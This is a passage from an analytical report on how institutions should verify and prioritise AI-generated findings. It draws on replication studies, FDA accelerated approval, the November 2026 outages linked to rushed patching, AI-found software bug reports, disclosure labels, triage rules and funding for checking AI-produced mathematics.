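Carol Ting, quoted in a 2024 blog post with the same title as the study, also objects that the study treats a replication without a statistically significant result as proof that the original was wrong. The organizers of the psychology project had warned against doing this. Some of the "failed" papers may be right, and citing those would not be a mistake.

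The main challenge comes from a larger study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), which compared citations to 228 psychology papers before and after they failed to replicate. Citations fell by 14%, from about 24 to 21 a year, and the drop grew with time. If 12% of the later citations were critical and none of the earlier ones were, favorable citations fell by about 24%.

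Both results can be true, because failed papers may start with many more citations and then lose some of them. Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of successful replications, so it is hard to say how much of the drop the failure caused. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy did have one. In their data, citations to failed papers fell by about nine a year after the replication projects, allowing for age, while citations to successful papers fell by about eight.

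Other evidence mostly favors the pessimists. von Hippel (2022) found that failed replications did little to reduce the influence of psychology findings. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, by Ankel-Peters and Fiala, examines critical comments that a leading journal published between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments, and the original papers kept their citations even when the critics had found a serious problem. However, the critics and the original authors often disagreed about whether the paper's contribution survived.

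Systems biology may be an exception. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that between 2013 and 2020, models that other people could reproduce received about 30% more citations than models they couldn't. A biologist has to run a model before extending it and notices if it doesn't work, whereas a psychologist can cite an experiment without repeating it. AI-generated claims in fields like psychology are therefore likely to keep spreading after someone refutes them.

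### Drugs sold before their final trial

Regulators have decades of experience letting people use findings before they are confirmed. Since 1992, a rule created during the AIDS epidemic has let the FDA grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumor size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company can then sell the drug but has to run a confirmatory trial.

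Many of those trials ran late. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that the FDA had approved 278 drug applications this way. Confirmatory trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were more than five years late, and one was almost 12 years late. Between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

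Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) examined what happened to 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, with more than five years of follow-up for each.

| Outcome | Number of 46 cancer uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still waiting for a decision | 7 |

Only 20 of the 46 had been shown to help patients live longer or better, so at least nine gained regular approval without that evidence. Companies can convert an approval to a regular one with evidence on another surrogate measure, such as the time before a tumor grows.

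Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how slow a reversal can be. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011, a large trial found no benefit in 2019, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A company selling a drug gains little from finishing a trial that could end its sales. Patients have less reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

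These problems don't make the program a mistake. It gave people with HIV access to drugs that worked while they could still benefit, and 20 of 46 is a respectable rate for treatments of serious cancers. But these drugs had already passed laboratory tests and trials in patients, and a regulator kept a list of deadlines for checking them. Most AI-generated candidates have none of this, so a smaller share of them should turn out to be true, and they should be less likely to be checked.

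### The November outages

Acting on a finding too quickly can also cause damage when the finding is true. In October 2026, AI helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. According to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, warned organizations on 21 October to install the fix at once or take their systems offline. In mid-November, five large organizations had failures in a single week, and many commentators blamed rushed patches.

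| Organization | Date | Stated cause | Evidence that rushed security patches caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | A dormant defect in a change that began in July | Weak |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Incompatible network routers, according to a contractor | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug | None published |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update | None published |
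| NSA | 17 November | PHP patches, according to the director of national intelligence | Good |

The NSA case is the best supported. The outage disrupted the agency's classified internal network for three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that the patching had kept some systems from coming back up, and several sources told CBS News the same. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance.

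The other cases are much weaker. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* reports that two types of router flooded the aviation network with messages after a cable upgrade, though the FAA hadn't confirmed this. The defect behind Microsoft's outage had been on its servers for more than three months, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), and the company ruled out AI tools as a cause. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) adds that about 14% of server capacity was offline for unrelated reasons and that a mechanism for containing such failures didn't work. Microsoft introduced the defect in a network fix but hasn't said what the fix was for.

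Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Senator Mark Warner and Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, both suspect hurried patching as a cause. Neuberger's suspicion was about the NSA, and Clayton's account supports it there. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked. So far, the link Hendrix and Faler drew between outages and rushed patches holds for one of five outages.

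The PHP flaws at the NSA were real, but no one had checked that the agency's own machines would restart with the patch installed. Trying the patch on a few machines first might have exposed the problem, but attackers could have used the flaws in the meantime, and the agencies' other advice was to disconnect. Delay doesn't guarantee a better check, either. Microsoft's load tests missed its defect because they used different traffic and older hardware with fewer processor cores, and three months of normal use didn't reveal it.

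### Throwing out true findings

In his warning about the fake entries, Hipp advised that anyone who sees new CVEs against SQLite "can probably assume they are fake". That was good advice for that batch, because reading all 55 reports at two hours each would have taken 110 hours to find one real bug.

The same rule would have done serious harm at curl, where 41 of the 45 reports in November described real defects. Both sets of reports probably came from AI systems, so "AI wrote it" is a poor reason to discard a report. Knowing who sent it and whether the attack runs is more useful. Even the SQLite batch contained a real bug, and if MITRE rejected every entry, as Coopersmith believed, it rejected that one too. Berger had found the bug by then, but only because a company had paid for the search.

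Some experts reject whole categories of work. Companies have closed bug bounties, two publishers reject simple studies based on one health survey, and a journal editor would have thrown out one of OpenAI's mathematics papers. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew make this distrust easier to defend, although most of its other papers may be correct.

The losses from this second mistake, ignoring true findings, are hard to count. A false vulnerability entry eventually annoys an engineer, who complains, but when nobody reads a report, nobody finds out that it was right. Institutions therefore hear much more about the false findings they accepted than about the true ones they ignored, and are likely to become too strict. Their strict rules also outlast the reasons for them. Maintainers who concluded in 2025 that AI reports were worthless would have been wrong about most of the ones that reached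 curl in 2026.

### What an "AI-generated" label does

Disclosure labels may not help readers decide what to trust. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that labeling a news headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". People assumed that the "AI-generated" label meant an AI had written everything without supervision.

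Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde (2024) found something similar with medical advice. They showed about 2,300 people identical answers to health questions and varied only the stated author. People who believed an AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor, rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

A label that lowers trust in true and false claims equally doesn't help readers tell them apart. Readers act on fewer false claims but ignore more true ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the true-positive rate, as in the factory. These experiments used members of the public, so specialists reading a technical paper may react differently.

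Labels also affect what authors admit. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments and found that people who disclosed their use of AI lost trust compared with people who said nothing. Honest authors therefore lose trust that dishonest ones keep unless someone finds out. A label that records how far a finding has been checked, such as "no outside laboratory has repeated this", would avoid much of this problem. It would apply equally to human work and give readers useful information.

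### Waiting or provisional use?

The argument for waiting is that people are bad at undoing their mistakes. Refuted psychology papers keep most of their citations, Makena stayed on sale for four years after its failed trial, and Hipp needed other people's help to remove fake reports about his own program. Using a finding early can also make people less likely to check it. If people can't take a finding back, a short wait protects them from harm that a later correction wouldn't repair.

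Many findings will never be checked, which is the argument for using them provisionally. At the load of 5 estimated for social science, four out of five claims that people act on would never get a replication. If about half of those are true, as in SCORE, a school system that waits for replication would ignore many methods that work. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* makes a related point with a simulation in which researchers replicate findings only after they attract interest. Nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations within three years, so much of the effort of checking every finding before publication would go to papers that hardly anyone uses. But this approach depends on findings being checked once they attract interest, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's results suggest that interest in wrong findings can grow for years.

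One compromise is to allow the use of unchecked findings under conditions set in advance. There must be some evidence beyond the AI system's account, such as a software crash that a second person has reproduced. Users must be able to reverse their decision to rely on the finding, and a named person must have the money and a deadline for the full check. If the deadline passes without a result, the permission ends. In December 2022, Congress moved drug approval in this direction by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and by giving it a faster way to withdraw drugs.

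The SQLite reports would have failed the first condition within minutes. The NSA could have met all of them by patching a few less important machines first and setting a deadline of a day or two for the rest. A government report could have cited the MIT study with a note that nobody outside had seen the data. Every later citation would have needed the same note, similar to von Hippel's proposal that authors should have to cite replications alongside the original.

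Much depends on whether anyone enforces the last condition. Even with a law and a regulator, a third of the unfinished drug trials were overdue, and in most of science nobody has the power to withdraw a finding from use. Provisional use therefore makes most sense in software, where an engineer can remove a bad patch within hours and an attacker may exploit an unpatched flaw within days. It makes least sense for claims that spread by citation or copying, because the people who first relied on them cannot recall them.

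## What should be checked first, and who should pay?

Provisional use works only if somebody has the time and money to do a full check later. Most fields have too little of both to check every finding, so they have to choose which ones to check and who pays.

### A rule for choosing

People should first check the findings for which the chance that the result changes a decision, times what is at stake, is largest per unit of checking cost:

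priority = p·S / c

Here *p* is the chance that the check changes a decision, *S* is what is at stake if it does, and *c* is the cost of the check. *p* depends on what people would do without the check. If a finding is 95% likely to be true, *p* is 95% if they would ignore it and 5% if they would use it. If nobody would act on the finding either way, *p* is zero and the finding belongs to the idle stock.

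Suppose a hospital group's only team of analysts receives three AI-generated claims on the same morning. The table lists the claims in order of arrival, with invented numbers. It shows the stakes per week because each week without an answer costs money.

| Claim | Chance the check changes a decision | At stake per week | Weeks to check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new schedule for operations would save money | 50% | $40,000 | 8 | 2,500 |
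| A costly drug works no better than a cheap one | 20% | $300,000 | 12 | 5,000 |
| The program that stores test results has a security flaw | 30% | $100,000 | 1 | 30,000 |

Checking all three takes 21 weeks in any order, but the expected loss from waiting differs.

| Order | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| First come, first served: schedule, drug, flaw | $1.99 million |
| Highest stakes first: drug, flaw, schedule | $1.53 million |
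| Quickest check first: flaw, schedule, drug | $1.47 million |
| Highest priority first: flaw, drug, schedule | $1.23 million |

Comparing two neighbors in the queue shows why the last order is best. If the drug goes first, the schedule waits 12 more weeks at an expected $20,000 a week, costing $240,000. If the schedule goes first, the drug waits eight more weeks at an expected $60,000 a week, costing $480,000. The same comparison works for any pair of neighbors. Operations researchers call this ordering Smith's rule, after Wayne Smith, who published it in 1956.

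The team has to guess *p* and *S*, but rough guesses are often enough. The flaw would still come first if the team had overestimated its stakes fivefold. The drug's rank is less certain, because if the chance of changing the decision is 5% instead of 20%, its priority falls to 1,250 and it goes last.

The rule works less well when findings keep arriving. If a new one-week flaw turned up every Monday, the team would never start on the drug, so it should reserve some of its time for slow checks. It should also check a few findings at random, because otherwise it would never learn how often the claims it skips are true.

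*Epistemic Throughput* (2026) sets a different target, which is to gain as much information as possible. In its formal model, a decision-maker screens a large pool of AI-generated candidates and can verify only a few. That target makes sense when nobody knows yet which decisions will depend on the findings. The hospital does know, and it would rather check a claim that is probably true and worth millions than one that has even odds of being true and is worth nothing.

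### Ignoring most software flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already encourages this kind of triage. Jay Gazlay, who runs its vulnerability management, told a conference on 28 October 2026 that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk. He advised federal agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers have demonstrably exploited. He also wants proof of a flaw's impact before he tells anyone to act.

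These criteria are quick substitutes for *p* and *S* because an engineer can often apply them without reading the code. They require an organization to know what software it runs and where, so Gazlay urged agencies to keep inventories and to make vendors list the components in their products. Since attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws, he is probably right that most flaws never matter to most organizations.

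But one of Gazlay's own examples complicates his advice. His team used an AI model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only crash a program, into one that lets an attacker run code on the machine. Attackers with a similar model could do the same, so a low severity rating may not hold once someone examines the flaw more closely. Agencies should therefore revisit the flaws they have set aside, at least on exposed systems.

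Along with the Treasury and the Department of War, CISA also helps run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced on 14 July 2026. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes it as a voluntary collaboration with industry. It takes in reports of AI-discovered flaws, validates them, removes duplicates and passes them to vendors through CISA's existing disclosure platform, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements rather than replaces private efforts (GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

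Removing duplicates centrally should save maintainers some work, but the bigger test will be how well the AI front end sorts incoming reports. Gazlay said the platform is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. If 200,000 arrived in a year and 1% of them each needed a day of human review, nine full-time people could handle them. If 10% did, the work would take about 90 people. CISA hasn't published figures on how well the sorting works.

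### Betting on which findings will replicate

In a replication market, researchers trade contracts that pay a dollar if a finding replicates. A price of 70 cents means the traders collectively think the finding has about a 70% chance of replicating. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled the results of four forecasting projects in the social and behavioral sciences, covering 103 findings. About half of the findings replicated. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that a finding will replicate, and a price below 50 cents as a prediction that it won't, the price correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of them.

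That is much better than a coin toss, and good enough to help choose what to check. But a survey of the researchers did almost as well, at 71%, so a journal could probably ask ten specialists instead of running a market. Both methods estimate only how likely a finding is to be true. Somebody still has to estimate the stakes, and traders have no special knowledge of which school systems are about to adopt a teaching method.

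Markets also need some replications, because otherwise the bets never settle. An organizer could open markets on 1,000 claims, replicate 50 chosen at random and pay out only on those. Traders would have a reason to think about every claim, since any might be among the 50. At $50,000 each, though, the replications would still cost $2.5 million.

### Different checks for different findings

*The Verification Bottleneck*, the ICLR 2026 paper on trust in AI-driven science, proposes markets as one part of a larger scheme. Its "verification cascades" give each finding a status that depends on how deeply people have checked it. For example, a theorem might have one status when its Lean code compiles and a higher one after a specialist has compared the formal statement with the original paper. The scheme treats unchecked AI claims as provisional, with explicit conditions for raising or lowering their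 status.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* describes a similar arrangement in more detail. Automated checks cover the format, consistency and basic statistics of every result. People inspect a random sample, plus anything the checks flag, and fully review only high-stakes claims. The random sample is a good idea for the same reason the hospital needs one.

The same proposal would apply lighter checks to AI agents with a good record in a field. This saves time when an agent's record predicts the quality of its new work, but records go out of date quickly. An agent's developer can replace the underlying model overnight, and in software, the quality of AI-written reports changed completely within about a year. It would be safer to reset the record with each new model.

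Both schemes are still proposals, and their success depends on how people use the labels. A journalist may well read "passed automated checks" as "verified".

### Problems that are claimed but not settled

An unchecked claim can affect research even if nobody uses it. In mathematics, most of the credit for a result goes to whoever proves it first. When a company announces that it has solved a problem a young mathematician has spent years on, that mathematician's work loses value before anyone knows whether the proof is right.

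Alicia Bañuelos, in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, describes the dilemma after OpenAI's October release. A young researcher doesn't know whether to continue on a topic that may be closed or may reopen, and the doubt can cost years. The column doesn't quote anyone in exactly this position, so it is unclear how many people are. Its named cases are slightly different:

- Constantin Kogler, a young mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and a colleague had spent ten days understanding and rewriting an AI system's proof of a conjecture. He was at a party when he saw on his phone that OpenAI had published a proof of it. He posted his own paper four hours later and says it is much better.
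- Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine saw amateurs use his method to have AI models produce results they didn't understand themselves. He feels pressure to publish quickly and calls the atmosphere toxic.
- Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says the release undercut the research programs of young mathematicians. He is also in a dispute with OpenAI over credit for the Navier–Stokes result, so he isn't a neutral witness.

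Checking the claim doesn't undo all the harm. The mathematician Terence Tao compares the announcement to a film spoiler, because nobody can explore a problem in the same way after learning that a solution exists. Steven Sivek, of a mathematicians' association that regards AI as a threat, says people have become more reluctant to share unfinished work.

Under the triage rule, mathematicians should first check papers on problems that people are working on now. Suppose a doctoral student plans to spend two years, or about 4,000 hours, on a problem that OpenAI claims to have solved, and the claim is 95% likely to be right. If she would otherwise carry on, a 50-hour check would save her up to 3,800 hours on average. If she would otherwise drop the problem, the check would have only a 5% chance of showing that she should keep going, but that chance is worth about 200 hours on average. Either way,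 the check is worth more than the time it takes, and she may be the best-qualified person to do it. Papers on active problems will be harder to identify if mathematicians have stopped telling each other what they are working on.

Colleagues can also reduce the harm by sharing credit. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes how Aluna Rizzoli used a method ChatGPT had suggested to find, in 43 hours of computing, an object that another group had sought for more than two years. He invited the group to write a joint paper.

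### Does research move to whatever is easy to check?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans, Nature, 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But research that used AI covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics, and the scientists working on it engaged with each other's work 22% less.

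AI seems to help individual careers while concentrating the field's attention. The study is observational, and most of its data come from before chatbots, when "using AI" usually meant machine learning. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists toward areas with plenty of data. Results in those areas aren't always easy to check. Protein structure has excellent data, but a laboratory still needs weeks or months to measure one protein. The study is therefore good evidence that attention is narrowing, but weak evidence that the difficulty of checking results is the cause.

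In the Leiden Declaration, mathematicians warn of a more direct effect, that questions suited to AI may get priority as technology companies become more involved (The Indian Express, *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*). Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports a related fear that researchers will focus on problems the new tools handle well and neglect others. In September, more than 20 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. They fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop (Mint).

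There is also a good case for the shift. Under the assumptions used earlier for mathematics, specialists can check ten times as many results if each has a formal proof. Others can also build on a checked result immediately, without redoing the work. If two questions are equally useful, a field gains by starting with the one whose answer is easier to check.

Researchers choose badly when they consider only how long a check takes. In the hospital example, doing the quickest checks first lost $240,000 more than following the rule, because the costly drug had to wait. A field that picks its questions by how quickly they can be answered makes the same mistake, and its members may not notice because every question they pick gets a clear answer.

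It isn't clear that the shift is happening among AI research agents. Ding and colleagues find the opposite in the literature on these agents, where the fields with the soundest checks have the smallest share of projects, and most agents work where checking depends on interpretation or no check exists. But they studied research on AI systems, not how many findings the systems produce, and that number is already large in mathematics.

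The best response may be to make important questions easier to check. The AI for Math Fund has awarded $18 million, in grants of up to $1 million, to 29 projects that build tools and datasets for mathematicians, according to the Human Computation Institute, one of the winners. The fund received 280 applications, so it could support only about one in ten.

### Should whoever makes the claim prove it?

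People who generate findings with AI currently leave most of the checking to others. A company that doesn't pay for the hours specialists spend reading its papers has little reason to limit how many it publishes.

The nine mathematicians who advise OpenAI want to shift some of this cost back. Their Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) formed after OpenAI approached some of them, but it is independent and its members are unpaid. It asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and issued *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, a week before the October release. The table compares some of its recommendations with what OpenAI did, mostly as described in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

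| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Gave about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model |
| Publish the model's name and the prompts | Published neither |
| Publish a summary of the reasoning and the cost | Published summaries for some results, and computing estimates |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the lab chose them | Published the number attempted, but not the problems themselves |
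| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Formalized 35% to 42% of the main results, and promised more |
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations |
| Fund the work of understanding the results, through independent nonprofits | Gave $5 million to a Simons Foundation program |

OpenAI followed the recommendations that were easy to combine with a large release but ignored the one that would have prevented it. AGMAI cannot enforce any of them. AGMAI member Martin Hairer warned that it would be naive to think AI labs wouldn't try to fit whatever the group said into their own publicity (El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*). The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, has urged all mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI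 (The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*).

In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit calls for a rule requiring everyone who uses AI agents, not only companies, to explain in detail how they got a result, as experimental scientists do. This would help others learn the methods and settle disputes over credit, though it wouldn't make a wrong proof easier to detect. A commenter on his post objected that mathematicians have no leverage over the companies. But journals have leverage over individual authors, who need publications, so the rule would probably bind graduate students who use chatbots before it bound companies like OpenAI.

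Ma proposes changing papers so that they present claims in a form easier to check than prose. This works best when the evidence takes authors little extra effort to produce. Someone reporting a software flaw can attach a working test in minutes, but someone making a claim about job training can't attach a replication.

### Limits, fees and deposits

Institutions can also reduce the number of submissions. The US National Institutes of Health limited each scientist to six grant applications a year from September 2025, after one person had submitted more than 40 in a single round, most of them apparently written at least partly by AI. A limit is simple to enforce, but it blocks further applications regardless of their quality.

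Submission fees can raise money for reviewers. In 2026 the AI conference IJCAI charged $100 per paper, waived if none of the paper's authors had another submission, and said the money would support reviewing. If two reviewers each spent five hours on a paper and earned $100 an hour, their work would cost $1,000, ten times the fee. Many researchers outside rich institutions couldn't pay a fee that covered all of it.

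A refundable deposit separates good submitters from bad ones better than a flat fee does. Suppose a software project asks for $50 with each bug report and returns it if the bug is real. Someone whose reports are 5% accurate loses $47.50 per report on average, while someone whose reports are 91% accurate, like the recent ones at curl, loses $4.50. But a deposit wouldn't have helped curl much with that batch, because most of the bugs were real and only their importance was in doubt. A deposit would also discourage a stranger who finds one serious flaw and doesn't want to pay to report it.

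### Public money, company money and credit

Governments have funded very few replications. The Dutch Research Council's replication program, one of the first, started in 2016 with €3 million, enough for about 60 experiments at the cancer biology project's cost per experiment. If social scientists replicated all 5,000 of the claims a year that people were assumed to act on, at $50,000 each, it would cost $250 million, close to the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation's social science directorate in recent years. Replicating the 500 with the highest priority would cost $25 million, a small sum next to what governments spend on programs that rest on such claims.

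AI companies have also started to contribute. On 15 October 2026, the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI committed $15 million to help mathematicians evaluate and understand AI-assisted results, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). Each company pledged $5 million, and Anthropic's share includes computing and access to Claude. The foundation will choose whom to fund, which fits AGMAI's condition that AI labs shouldn't direct the work.

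At $100 an hour, OpenAI's $5 million would pay for 50,000 hours of reading, more than twice the estimated time needed to read its unformalized October papers. But the money is for workshops, conferences and special programs, and few people can read any given paper. The $5 million is also less than a quarter of the $22.5 million that, according to Mint, the company's week of work on Navier–Stokes and other problems would have cost at its public prices. OpenAI is also giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, which may add to the queue because they can use the models to produce results as well as check them.

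In software, Anthropic pledged $4 million to open-source security organizations when it launched Project Glasswing. That is about $790 for each of the 5,087 reports it had sent by November, or roughly one day of an engineer's time. This would be fair payment if it reached the maintainers who did the work, but the organizations also have other uses for the money. Companies that rely on the software have more at stake than Anthropic or the maintainers and could pay for checks themselves, as Bank of America did when it hired contractors to patch flaws. But those contractors fix the bank's systems, not necessarily the free software those systems use.

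Paying checkers speeds up their work but makes them only slightly more likely to agree to do it. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor (2014) ran an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Cutting the deadline from six weeks to four sped up reports, and a $100 payment for meeting the deadline sped them up further, with no clear loss of quality. In a later trial, *Critical Care Medicine* offered some reviewers $250, and 53% of them accepted the invitation, compared with 48% of those offered nothing. Money alone would therefore add only a little capacity where specialists are already busy.

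Academics may respond more to what gets them hired. *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026), from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard, recommends that departments give credit for turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. It also recommends that they put less weight on being first, especially when an AI tool can produce the argument with little work, and that they value independent proofs and partial progress that AI results have overtaken. During the transition, departments might let job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements, since a company may claim to have solved a young mathematician's proposed problem before the interview.
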